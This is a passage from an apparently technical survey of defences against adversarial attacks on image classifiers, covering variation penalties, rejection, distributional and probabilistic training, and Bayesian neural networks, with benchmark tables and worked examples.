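Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when robustness to a source perturbation set S, used in training, carries over to a larger target set T that contains it. They divide the network into a feature extractor h and a classifier g that acts on the features. The variation of h over a perturbation set N is the largest distance between the features of any two points in the set, averaged over images:

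$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big]$$

Let x_S and x_T be the points with the highest loss in S(x) and T(x). Both are in T(x), because T contains S. Suppose a change in the output of g changes the loss by at most ρ times as much, and a change in the features changes that output by at most σ times as much. Then

$$L(x_T)-L(x_S)\ \le\ \rho\sigma\,\|h(x_T)-h(x_S)\|_2\ \le\ \rho\sigma\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2$$

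Averaging over images shows that the gap between the target loss and the source loss is at most ρσV(h,T).

The trainer doesn't know T and so can't measure V(h,T). Dai and colleagues therefore assume an expansion function s, an increasing function for which V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)) for every feature extractor the network could learn. The gap is then at most ρσs(V(h,S)), and reducing the variation over S lowers this bound. Adding that variation to the adversarial loss gives the training objective

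$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

In most of the experiments h is the whole network, so the second term penalises differences between the class scores of two perturbed images. PGD searches for both images together. In TRADES, one of the two is always the clean image.

An expansion function doesn't always exist. If S contains only the clean image, the variation over S is zero for every h, so it can't bound the variation over T. For a linear h, doubling the budget doubles the variation. Dai and colleagues proved that a linear expansion function also exists between different norms for a linear h that meets a further condition, but they didn't prove this for deep networks. Among 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks, doubling an L∞ budget of 8/255 multiplied the variation by at most 1.72. Adding L∞ changes of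 8/255 to an L2 set with a budget of 0.5 multiplied the variation by as much as 16, so the bound can be very loose when the sets differ in shape.

The penalty still helped in practice. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The union covers the training attack, L∞ at 12/255, L2 at 1, StAdv and ReColor, and the StAdv column counts an image as correct only if it also withstands the training attack:

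| Training | Clean | Training attack | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | 82.83% | 47.47% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| L∞ with the penalty | 72.91% | 48.84% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| L2, 0.5 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| L2 with the penalty | 85.21% | 67.38% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

With L2 training, union accuracy rose by 11 points and clean accuracy fell by about three, a much better trade-off than with L∞ training. When Dai and colleagues added the penalty to perceptual training at its larger budget, union accuracy over L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColor rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%. Accuracy under LPA rose from 9.8% to 30.8%, so the penalty mostly helped against attacks that use the same AlexNet distance as the training.

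### Rejecting suspicious inputs

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, let the classifier refuse to answer. Ordinary adversarial training demands a confident, correct prediction everywhere in the perturbation set, and Stutz and colleagues argue that networks can't sensibly extend this behaviour beyond the set. Low confidence is easier to extend. For each batch, their algorithm leaves half the images clean and alters the rest to give some wrong class the highest possible confidence. It then trains the network to predict

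$$\tilde y=\lambda\,y+(1-\lambda)\tfrac1K,\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{10}$$

where y puts all the probability on the correct class and 1/K is an equal probability for each of K classes. With ten classes, a perturbation of one-tenth of the budget gives a target of about 0.41 for the correct class. At half the budget, the target is almost exactly 0.1 for every class. After training, the classifier rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold, which keeps 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly.

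Stutz and colleagues measured the error rate on attacked images that pass the threshold. On CIFAR-10, with training on L∞ attacks only, their method had an error rate of 52.2% under L2 attacks, compared with 98.4% for an adversarially trained network that could also reject inputs. Under L∞ attacks with twice the perturbation budget used in training, their method did hardly better than that network, at 92.4% compared with 93.7%. These figures aren't comparable with robust accuracy, because a rejected adversarial example doesn't count as an error. An attacker who only wants the system to stop answering could still succeed.

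Their own tests suggested that the attacks were missing adversarial examples. On SVHN, the error rate was 23.6% under the best single attack run but 39.1% when all 84 runs were combined. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) later used a stronger attack, which cut the method's robustness to unseen attacks from 38.2% to 8.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.3% to 9.1% on SVHN. Most of the apparent generalisation on these two datasets therefore came from testing with weak attacks. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) suggests that the method is vulnerable because training calibrates the confidence in the correct class, while rejection depends on the highest confidence in any class, which may be badly calibrated when the prediction is wrong.

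### The defences under one benchmark

Li and colleagues ran most of the other defences through OODRobustBench. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 and separates the two threat-shift attacks that limit a norm from the other four:

| Training | Network | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | Two norm attacks | Four other attacks | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | ResNet-18 | 83.4% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 19.1% | 27.9% |
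| L∞ with variation penalty | ResNet-18 | 72.9% | 48.9% | 43.3% | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| Random choice | ResNet-50 | 85.2% | 22.1% | 31.0% | 12.7% | 18.8% |
| Maximum loss | ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 25.6% | 29.8% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
| Average loss | ResNet-50 | 86.8% | 39.9% | 41.7% | 25.0% | 30.5% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 71.6% | 28.6% | 33.1% | 48.4% | 43.3% |
| Perceptual with variation penalty | ResNet-50 | 72.5% | 29.4% | 33.6% | 55.0% | 47.8% |

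Compared with plain L∞ training, perceptual training with the penalty gains 20 points under threat shift and loses 20 points against the original L∞ attack. The networks have different architectures, but this probably explains little of the loss, since Laidlaw and colleagues' L∞-trained ResNet-50 had 49.0% accuracy under the same attack. That network is also a fairer comparison for the gain. It had 4.8% accuracy under StAdv and 54.5% under ReColor, while perceptual training with the penalty reached 61.8% and 70.7% without training on either attack.

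The average over six attacks still overstates the benefit of perceptual training. PPGD and LPA limit the same AlexNet distance that perceptual training uses, and only two of the six attacks are norm attacks. Against those two, plain L∞ training is 12 points ahead. L∞ training is therefore the better choice for a defender who mainly expects small pixel changes, while perceptual training is better against recolouring and warping.

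Li and colleagues warn that StAdv and ReColor were not unforeseen attacks for the networks trained on the random, maximum or average loss, because their training included both. Even with this advantage, none of these networks averaged more than 30.5%. Another method combined MSD with REx, a technique for generalising across data sources, by treating each attack as a separate source. It reached only 26.1%, below plain L∞ training.

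A large loss of L∞ robustness may not be necessary. The network trained with hypersphere embedding did almost as well on the same six attacks and was more robust to the original attack than the network with plain L∞ training, though it was larger. Perceptual training doesn't help with shifted images either. With the penalty, its robust accuracy under dataset shift was 17.4%, compared with 30.2% for plain L∞ training.

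### Adapting after deployment

In their 2024 position paper, Dai and colleagues say that when a new attack appears after deployment, a defence should stay robust to earlier attacks, have some robustness to the new one from the start, recover fully and quickly, and remain accurate on clean inputs throughout. In one version of the problem, continual adaptive robustness, the defender learns which perturbations the new attack uses. In the other, adversarial resilience, the defender sees only the attacked inputs, which makes it harder to generate more training examples. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes adding a regulariser when retraining for new attacks.

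Fine-tuning on each new attack in turn can destroy the robustness a network already had. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an L∞-robust network on one attack after another, for three epochs each, it lost more robust accuracy than it gained. Training on norm attacks improved robustness to most of the distortions, but training on most distortions reduced robustness to norm attacks.

They explain this with an approximation for small changes in the weights. Let R be the average adversarial loss over the old and new attacks, and ψ the angle between its gradient and the gradient of the new attack's loss. If the curvature of R is at most κ, an update of size ‖Δθ‖ along the new attack's gradient changes R by at most about

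$$-\|\nabla R\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi+\tfrac12\kappa\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

This is negative only when ‖Δθ‖ is below 2‖∇R‖cos ψ/κ. The largest safe weight update therefore shrinks as the attacks conflict more, and no update is guaranteed to be safe when ψ is 90 degrees or more.

Continuing to train on the old attacks avoids much of the problem. In the fine-tuning experiments on 21 attacks, choosing attacks at random raised average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 18 points and took about 40 minutes per dataset. Fast recovery therefore looks feasible for small images if the defender knows how to generate the new attack.

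### Cleaning the input instead

Adversarial purification aims to remove the perturbation before classification, without changing the classifier's weights. Most methods use a generative model, often a diffusion model, to turn the attacked image into one that resembles clean data. The defender doesn't need to choose a perturbation set for training the classifier, but every prediction takes extra computation.

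The two approaches can also be combined. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe earlier work that fine-tunes the purifier with an adversarial loss, and they fine-tune their own purifier with a classification loss. Their method uses a network that hides patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. Small perturbations badly disrupt the relationships between patches that this network relies on, so the method adjusts the input to reduce the disruption. They report better results than earlier defences on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet under adaptive attacks. But the method runs an optimisation loop at test time, and RobustBench excludes defences that do this.

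## Training against a probability distribution of perturbations

PGD training updates the weights using one perturbation per image, the most damaging one that the attack finds. Several methods use a probability distribution over perturbations instead. The classifier still has a single set of weights, unlike a Bayesian network, which has a distribution over them. If q(δ) is the probability of adding the perturbation δ to an image, the objective becomes

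$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim q}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]\Big]$$

The effect of this training depends on how q is chosen. A uniform q gives training on random noise, which hardly helped in Goodfellow and colleagues' control experiment. An adversary who could choose any q would put all the probability on the worst perturbation, because an average can't exceed its largest term, and this would restore the usual min-max objective. For example, if an image has three possible perturbations with losses of 0, 1 and 3, a uniform q gives an average loss of 1.33, while the worst-case loss is 3. Most of the methods below aim for something between these two extremes.

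### A budget shared between images

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) let the adversary alter the whole distribution of images at once. This is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst distribution near the original one. They measure nearness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change to the images needed to turn one distribution into the other. The change from x to x′ is usually measured as ‖x′ − x‖₂². Because the limit applies to the average change, the adversary can change some images a lot and others hardly at all.

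A fixed budget makes the problem intractable for deep networks, so they charge the adversary for distance instead:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\big\{L(\theta,x',y)-\tau\|x'-x\|_2^2\big\}\Big]$$

A larger τ means smaller perturbations and less robustness. (Sinha and colleagues call this penalty γ, but the γ of the Bayesian adversary below has the opposite effect.) Suppose the loss rises by 4 per unit of change in one image and by 1 in another. With τ = 2, the worst changes have sizes 1 and 0.25, and they raise the average loss by 2.13. Splitting the same total squared size equally between the two images would raise it by 1.82.

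For each image, the algorithm takes 15 gradient steps to increase the penalised loss, then updates the weights using the resulting image. Each image still gets a single perturbation, so the distribution is formed by the whole altered dataset. If the loss is smooth and τ is large enough, the penalised loss has only one peak, which gradient ascent reliably finds. PGD has no such guarantee. Networks with ReLU units aren't smooth, so the MNIST experiments used a smooth alternative.

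The method also certifies an upper bound on the worst-case average loss. For any budget ρ, this loss is, with high probability, at most τρ plus the average penalised loss on the training data, plus an error term that shrinks as the training set grows. The bound applies to the average loss, not to individual images. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the error term may be too large for security-critical uses.

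On MNIST, a network was trained with the Wasserstein method for L2 robustness and tested with PGD in both L2 and L∞, so the L∞ attack was unforeseen. With a small training budget, it resisted both attacks better than a network trained with L2 PGD, and both networks had at least 99% clean accuracy. At a larger training budget, the Wasserstein method did better than L∞ PGD training under imperceptible attacks in both norms but worse under large ones, especially in L∞.

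A control task gave a sharper test of unforeseen changes. A program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps while the algorithm adversarially altered the simulated states. When the researchers doubled the pole's mass, this program balanced it for 334 steps on average, compared with 150 for an ordinarily trained program. With gravity five times as strong, the figures were 398 and 190. The experiment did not compare either program with a PGD-trained one.

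Later work applied the approach to stronger image classifiers. *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2025) extended TRADES to distributional attacks and used the extended method to fine-tune models from RobustBench. Fine-tuning improved robustness to distributional attacks and preserved robustness to ordinary ones, but it helped less for models already trained on 20 to 100 million generated images. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) uses Wasserstein attacks on networks that hedge financial risk. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) considers the distribution of prompts a language model may receive.

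### A learned distribution for each image

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, learn a separate distribution p for each image. To stop p from collapsing onto one perturbation, they reward its entropy H(p), which is larger when the probability is more spread out:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]+\lambda H(p)\Big]$$

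In the main version, the change to each pixel is ε tanh(u), where u has a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so every sample stays within the L∞ budget. For each batch, the algorithm

1. draws five perturbations per image and takes a gradient step on the means and standard deviations to raise the inner objective,
2. repeats this seven times, and
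3. updates the classifier's weights using the resulting distributions.

This takes about five times as long as PGD training with the same number of steps. Two faster versions train a second network to produce the distribution for any image. The table shows clean accuracy and union accuracy under a range of white-box attacks for the main version:

| Dataset and budget | PGD training, clean | PGD training, union | Distributional, clean | Distributional, union |
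|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 86.91% | 48.26% | 86.89% | 50.56% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 61.45% | 24.49% | 62.70% | 27.13% |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 95.07% | 73.38% | 95.70% | 75.55% |

The gains are two to three points, with little or no loss of clean accuracy, but they partly reflect a weak baseline. When Dong and colleagues trained both methods with early stopping and better-tuned weight decay, the advantage on CIFAR-10 was 0.8 points under 100-step PGD.

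They suggest that the method works because its perturbations are more varied. Samples from a learned distribution were on average 1.95 apart in L2 distance, compared with 1.56 for perturbations from repeated runs of PGD. Variety is a plausible explanation because the samples were hardly more damaging than PGD's, with a PGD-trained network reaching 49.97% accuracy on them and 50.03% under 20-step PGD.

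Dong and colleagues call the test attacks "unseen", by which they mean other attacks within the same threat model. All of these attacks, including FGSM, PGD and a momentum attack, searched the L∞ set used in training. The experiments therefore show slightly better robustness to other search algorithms but provide no evidence about new perturbation sets.

### Leaving out the rarest failures

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that adversarial training gives up too much clean accuracy to protect against a few rare perturbations. They replace the maximum loss with the smallest number u that the loss exceeds for at most a share ρ of random perturbations:

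$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min\big\{u:\ \mathbb{P}_\delta\big(L(\theta,x+\delta,y)>u\big)\le\rho\big\}\Big]$$

For the losses 0, 1 and 3, setting ρ to one third gives u = 1, since only one of the three perturbations has a higher loss. With any smaller ρ, u is 3.

This quantity is hard to minimise directly, so the algorithm minimises an upper bound called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It is the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations, which equals

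$$\min_\alpha\ \alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\max(0,\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\alpha)\big]$$

In the example, ρ = 2/3 gives a CVaR of 2, the average of 1 and 3. For each image, the algorithm draws random perturbations uniformly from the L∞ set, without using gradients to search for worse ones. It then adjusts α by gradient descent and updates the weights using the losses above α.

Robey and colleagues compared their method with PGD training on three datasets, at budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 0.3 for MNIST. The last column is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under at least 99% of random perturbations:

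| Dataset and training | Clean | PGD attack | 99% of random perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
| CIFAR-10, probabilistic | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |
| SVHN, PGD | 91.19% | 44.89% | 83.82% |
| SVHN, probabilistic | 95.00% | 3.11% | 91.74% |
| MNIST, PGD | 99.16% | 94.45% | 98.34% |
| MNIST, probabilistic | 99.32% | 26.03% | 98.54% |

The method keeps almost all the clean accuracy of ordinary training, and under random perturbations it does better than PGD training. Under a PGD attack, its CIFAR-10 network is no more accurate than an ordinarily trained one, which scores 1.25%.

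### How an attacker finds rare perturbations

A linear classifier shows why protection against 99% of perturbations may do little to stop an attacker. With an L2 budget, a random perturbation typically changes the margin by about 1/√d as much as the worst one, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1/55 as much. Perturbations with at least half the effect of the worst one make up less than one part in 10¹⁵⁰ of the set, so random sampling would almost certainly never produce one. An attacker who knows the gradient can find the worst perturbation in one step.

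Robey and colleagues proved a theorem that relies on the same geometry. For two Gaussian classes and an L2 budget, the extra error from requiring robustness to a share 1 − ρ of perturbations shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. This holds for any fixed ρ above zero, but the extra error doesn't vanish when ρ is zero. Probabilistic robustness reduces accuracy only slightly in high dimensions because nearly all random perturbations are weak, so it is a reasonable aim for sensor noise but a poor one for a white-box attacker.

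*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. Its CIFAR-10 network trained with CVaR had 33.45% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0.0% under AutoAttack, so it appeared robust to PGD only because the test was weak. CVaR training also took 61 seconds per epoch, twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and colleagues had described it as needing much less computation.

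They also dispute its advantage under random noise. They report that Robey and colleagues' code includes images that the network misclassifies even without noise. Leaving these images out, as they do, affects the ranking. The table's "all images" columns show their figures multiplied by clean accuracy. The networks are all ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the noise is uniform, with a maximum size of 0.03 (about 8/255) or 0.12.

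| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | 99% of noise at 0.03, correct images | Same, all images | Average accuracy at 0.12, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 66.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 82.4% |

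PGD training scores best or nearly best when each network is tested only on images it classifies correctly without noise. Across all images, random-noise training gives more correct answers under mild noise and is ten times faster. At four times the noise, PGD training is well ahead on both measures. It is also more robust to a change in the type of noise. With noise of size 0.12, a network trained on uniform noise kept 49.3% of its correct answers under Gaussian noise, while the PGD-trained network kept 91.5%.

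AT-PR, a method from 2025, combines the two aims. It runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest surrounding region of other adversarial examples. This keeps most of the robustness to AutoAttack, but training takes more than five times as long as PGD training. Based on such results, Zhang and colleagues suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random perturbations. Their evidence supports this for large or unfamiliar noise, but less clearly for mild noise of a known kind.

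### The Bayesian adversary

Ding, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *How to beat a Bayesian adversary*, use a distribution in which more damaging perturbations are more likely:

$$q(\delta)=\frac{\exp\big(\gamma L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big)}{\int_{S}\exp\big(\gamma L(\theta,x+\delta',y)\big)\,d\delta'}$$

The adversary starts with a uniform prior over S, the set of allowed perturbations, and multiplies it by exp(γL), which takes the place of the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Only the attack is Bayesian, and the defender still trains one set of weights by gradient descent.

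For losses of 0, 1 and 3 and γ = 1, the three exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Dividing each by their total, 23.80, gives the probabilities. The weighted loss is then (0 × 1 + 1 × 2.72 + 3 × 20.09)/23.80 = 2.65.

| γ | Probability of loss 0 | Probability of loss 1 | Probability of loss 3 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% | 2.65 |
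| 2 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98.0% | 2.96 |
| γ → ∞ | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 |

At γ = 0 this is training on random noise, and as γ grows it approaches training on the worst case. Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020) had already sampled perturbations from a distribution that favours high losses, in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*. The method is also closely related to Dong and colleagues', because if their p could take any shape, the best choice would be this q with γ = 1/λ. They set λ = 0.01, which corresponds to γ = 100 and is close to the worst case when losses differ by much more than 0.01.

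The two objectives still behave differently, because Ding and colleagues minimise the weighted loss without an entropy term. Its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\nabla_\theta L]+\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}_q(L,\nabla_\theta L)$$

The covariance appears because changing the weights also changes q. In the example at γ = 1, the objective's gradient is 1.14 times the gradient of the largest loss plus about −0.07 times the gradient of each of the other two, so a weight update can increase the smaller losses. If the loss of 0 rises to 1, the classifier has got worse, but the objective falls from 2.65 to 2.57 because probability moves away from the worst perturbation. With Dong and colleagues' entropy term and an unrestricted p, a higher loss on any perturbation always raises the objective.

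The training algorithm, Abram, approximates q with a set of perturbations called particles. At each update, it

1. moves every particle by a gradient step that raises the loss, adds Gaussian noise, and projects the result back into S,
2. repeats this ten times, and
3. updates the weights using the particles' average gradient plus γ times their covariance.

The particles carry over to the next update. Ding and colleagues proved that the idealised algorithm, with infinitely many particles and continuous time, converges to the best weights under assumptions that hold only for simple problems. Using 128 particles for every image takes too much computation on larger datasets, so a second version gives each image in a batch one particle. This version computes the covariance across the whole batch, which mixes differences between perturbations with differences between images.

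The experiments compare Abram with fast one-step training, not PGD training, so they don't measure whether it improves on the usual baseline. The table gives results for the batch version. Training used budgets of 0.2 on MNIST and, for Abram, 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Testing used half these budgets, 0.1 and 8/255.

| Test | Abram | Fast training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 99.28% | 99.44% |
| MNIST, Auto-PGD | 95.86% | 98.84% |
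| CIFAR-10, clean | 65.35% | 55.61% |
| CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD | 11.15% | 43.70% |
| CIFAR-10, Wasserstein attack | 58.04% | 55.30% |
| CIFAR-10, sample from q | 62.52% | 55.83% |

Abram was far weaker than fast training under Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10. It beat fast training under the Wasserstein attack, an unforeseen attack that moves brightness between nearby pixels, but only because its clean accuracy was higher. The attack lowered Abram's accuracy by seven points and fast training's by less than one. Abram also led under samples from q, the attack it was designed to resist. On CIFAR-10 that attack used γ = 0.001, which makes it almost the same as random noise, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to an attacker.

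### Probabilistic adversarial training

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) makes the same trade-off more explicitly. It uses noisy gradient steps to sample perturbations from a distribution proportional to exp(c₂L − c₁‖δ‖₂²). This resembles the Bayesian adversary, but penalises distance instead of setting a fixed limit. The method then weights each loss by exp(−βL) when updating the classifier, so that the most damaging samples count for less.

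Zhang and colleagues derive their method from a lower bound on the probability that a prediction stays correct under random noise. When an input is misclassified, the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2. The chance that noise causes an error is therefore at most the average loss under noise divided by ln 2. They write their objective as a KL divergence between two distributions, but apart from constants it equals this average loss. Optimising it exactly would be the same as training on inputs with Gaussian noise.

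The practical algorithm is different because β is tiny. At the suggested value of 0.001, losses of 0 and 3 get weights that differ by only 0.3%, so the algorithm is close to plain training on the sampled perturbations. Removing the weights lowered accuracy under the strongest noise from 67.12% to 63.98% for one CIFAR-100 network and made almost no difference for another (59.78% and 59.83%). Such small differences in weight seem unlikely to cause a three-point change, which may instead be variation between training runs.

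Compared with PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy under the strongest noise from 77.03% to 80.62% but lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 45.80% to 32.53%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 46.90% to 59.78% under noise and fell from 22.48% to 17.50% under attack. Zhang and colleagues call the loss under attack nominal, but on CIFAR-10 it is 13 points, compared with a gain of less than four under noise. They attribute the loss to PGD training's focus on anomalous worst cases, which are the cases an attacker looks for.

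## Bayesian models and Bayesian accounts of adversarial training

A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over the posterior, as in the earlier example with weight settings A and B. It can't try every possible setting, so it draws several sets of weights, runs the image through each of the resulting networks and averages the class probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x,D)\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(y\mid x,\theta_i),\qquad \theta_i\sim p(\theta\mid D)$$

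D is the training data. The sampled networks all fit D well, but their predictions can differ on unfamiliar inputs, and the size of the difference measures uncertainty. Averaging the predictions might make a Bayesian neural network harder to fool, and high uncertainty might reveal that someone has altered the input.

### Approximating the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples that approach the true posterior as it runs longer. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the gold standard, but it takes too much computation for large networks.

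Variational inference is faster. It chooses a simple family of distributions and looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior in KL divergence. Usually q gives each weight an independent normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of values to learn. Finding the closest q is equivalent to maximising

$$\mathcal F(q)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

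The first term is higher when q favours weights that fit the data, and the second keeps q close to the prior p(θ). In the example with A and B, the two gave the observed labels probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02. The objective is −3.22 whether q puts all the probability on A or splits it equally. The exact posterior, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, gives −3.00, the highest possible value. With real networks, the simple family rarely contains the exact posterior, so the best q is only an approximation.

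### The argument that gradients cancel

An attacker who runs FGSM or PGD on a Bayesian network has to combine the gradients of many sampled networks. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that under ideal conditions the average gradient is zero at almost every clean input. The conditions are unlimited training data, an extremely large and fully trained network, the exact posterior, and a prior that doesn't favour any weights over others. The proof has two steps:

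1. Real images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Under the ideal conditions, every sampled network has zero loss everywhere on this surface, so its loss can rise only in directions that leave the surface.
2. For every network whose loss rises in one such direction, another network fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. The posterior gives both the same probability, so their gradients cancel.

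Suppose one pixel has the same mid-grey value in every image. The data then don't determine how a network should respond when an attacker changes that pixel by b. One network might give the correct class a score of 1 + 3b and another 1 − 3b, with a positive score meaning a correct answer. An attacker can fool either network by changing the pixel by slightly more than 1/3, but the two changes go in opposite directions. The slopes cancel when the scores are averaged, so the average score is 1 whatever the attacker does to the pixel.

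*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) extended the argument using the fact that infinitely wide Bayesian networks behave like Gaussian processes, which are well-understood distributions over functions. It also reported experiments in which Bayesian networks resisted attacks that don't use gradients.

The theorem covers only the gradient at the clean image, so it doesn't guarantee robustness to every change within a budget. For example, if the two scores were 1 + 3b − 5b² and 1 − 3b − 5b², their slopes would still cancel at b = 0, but their average would be 1 − 5b², which is negative at b = 0.5. PGD with a random start could find this error, because the average gradient is zero only at the clean image.

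Carbone and colleagues tested their prediction on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with networks trained by HMC and by variational inference. At an L∞ budget of 0.1, the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST was 96.0% under FGSM, 97.0% under 15-step PGD, and 85.0% when every pixel was randomly changed by +0.1 or −0.1. Random changes and one-step FGSM each reduced accuracy more than PGD did on three of the four networks. Carbone and colleagues took the success of the random changes as evidence that the gradients had vanished as predicted. Both patterns are also on Athalye and colleagues' list of signs that an attack is searching badly.

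### Errors in the attack code

Feng and colleagues found three problems in the published code. One problem was that the code applied softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, twice. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, which weakens the gradient that the attack follows. Another was that some scores were so large that the computer rounded their gradients to zero, an accidental case of gradient masking.

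The third problem was that the attack averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses, although the classifier averages their predictions. In an invented two-class example, two sampled networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30, an average of 0.645. One perturbation lowers the second probability to 0.02, and another lowers the first to 0.60:

| Perturbation | Probabilities | Average loss | Average probability |
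|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99, 0.02 | 1.96 | 0.505 |
| Second | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.450 |

An attack on the average loss produces the first perturbation, which increases the loss of a network that is already wrong but leaves the averaged prediction correct. An attack on the loss of the averaged prediction produces the second perturbation, which makes that prediction wrong.

After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues tested the MNIST networks again, using 40 PGD steps:

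| Network | Clean | FGSM, reported | FGSM, retested | PGD, reported | PGD, retested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.89% | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference | 97.35% | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

They accept the theorem but doubt that it describes networks of practical size. Carbone and colleagues had themselves warned that nobody has a rigorous way to measure how close a real network is to the ideal limit.

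### Bayesian networks against ordinary ones

Feng and colleagues also trained new networks with HMC and three approximate methods. These were standard variational inference; Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units when making predictions; and function-space variational inference, a newer method that works with the functions a network computes instead of its weights. The table gives accuracy under 40-step PGD, at L∞ budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The model was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a four-layer network for the other two datasets.

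| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.57% | 6.73% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52% | 5.37% | 4.23% |
| Variational inference | 0.64% | 5.50% | 5.25% |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.60% | 5.45% | 5.18% |
| Ordinary training | 1.10% | 8.02% | 4.74% |

None of the Bayesian networks was meaningfully more robust than an ordinary one, even at smaller budgets. The HMC result matters most because it makes a crude approximation of the posterior a less likely explanation for this lack of improvement.

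Uncertainty didn't reliably reveal the attacks either. Half the test images were clean and half attacked, and each network rejected the images it was least certain about. Feng and colleagues scored the networks by their accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If every attack succeeds, a perfect detector scores about 87.5%, random rejection 50% and the worst possible detector 12.5%. The strongest attack, PGD+, uses 40 steps to fool the classifier and another 40 to make it more certain. On MNIST, the HMC network scored 60.2% and the three approximate methods scored between 17.5% and 27.3%. On CIFAR-10, all scores were close to 20%, so the networks mostly rejected the clean images. Under FGSM, the same MNIST detectors scored 75% to 89%, which may explain why earlier tests with weak attacks were encouraging.

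### Adversarial training of a Bayesian network

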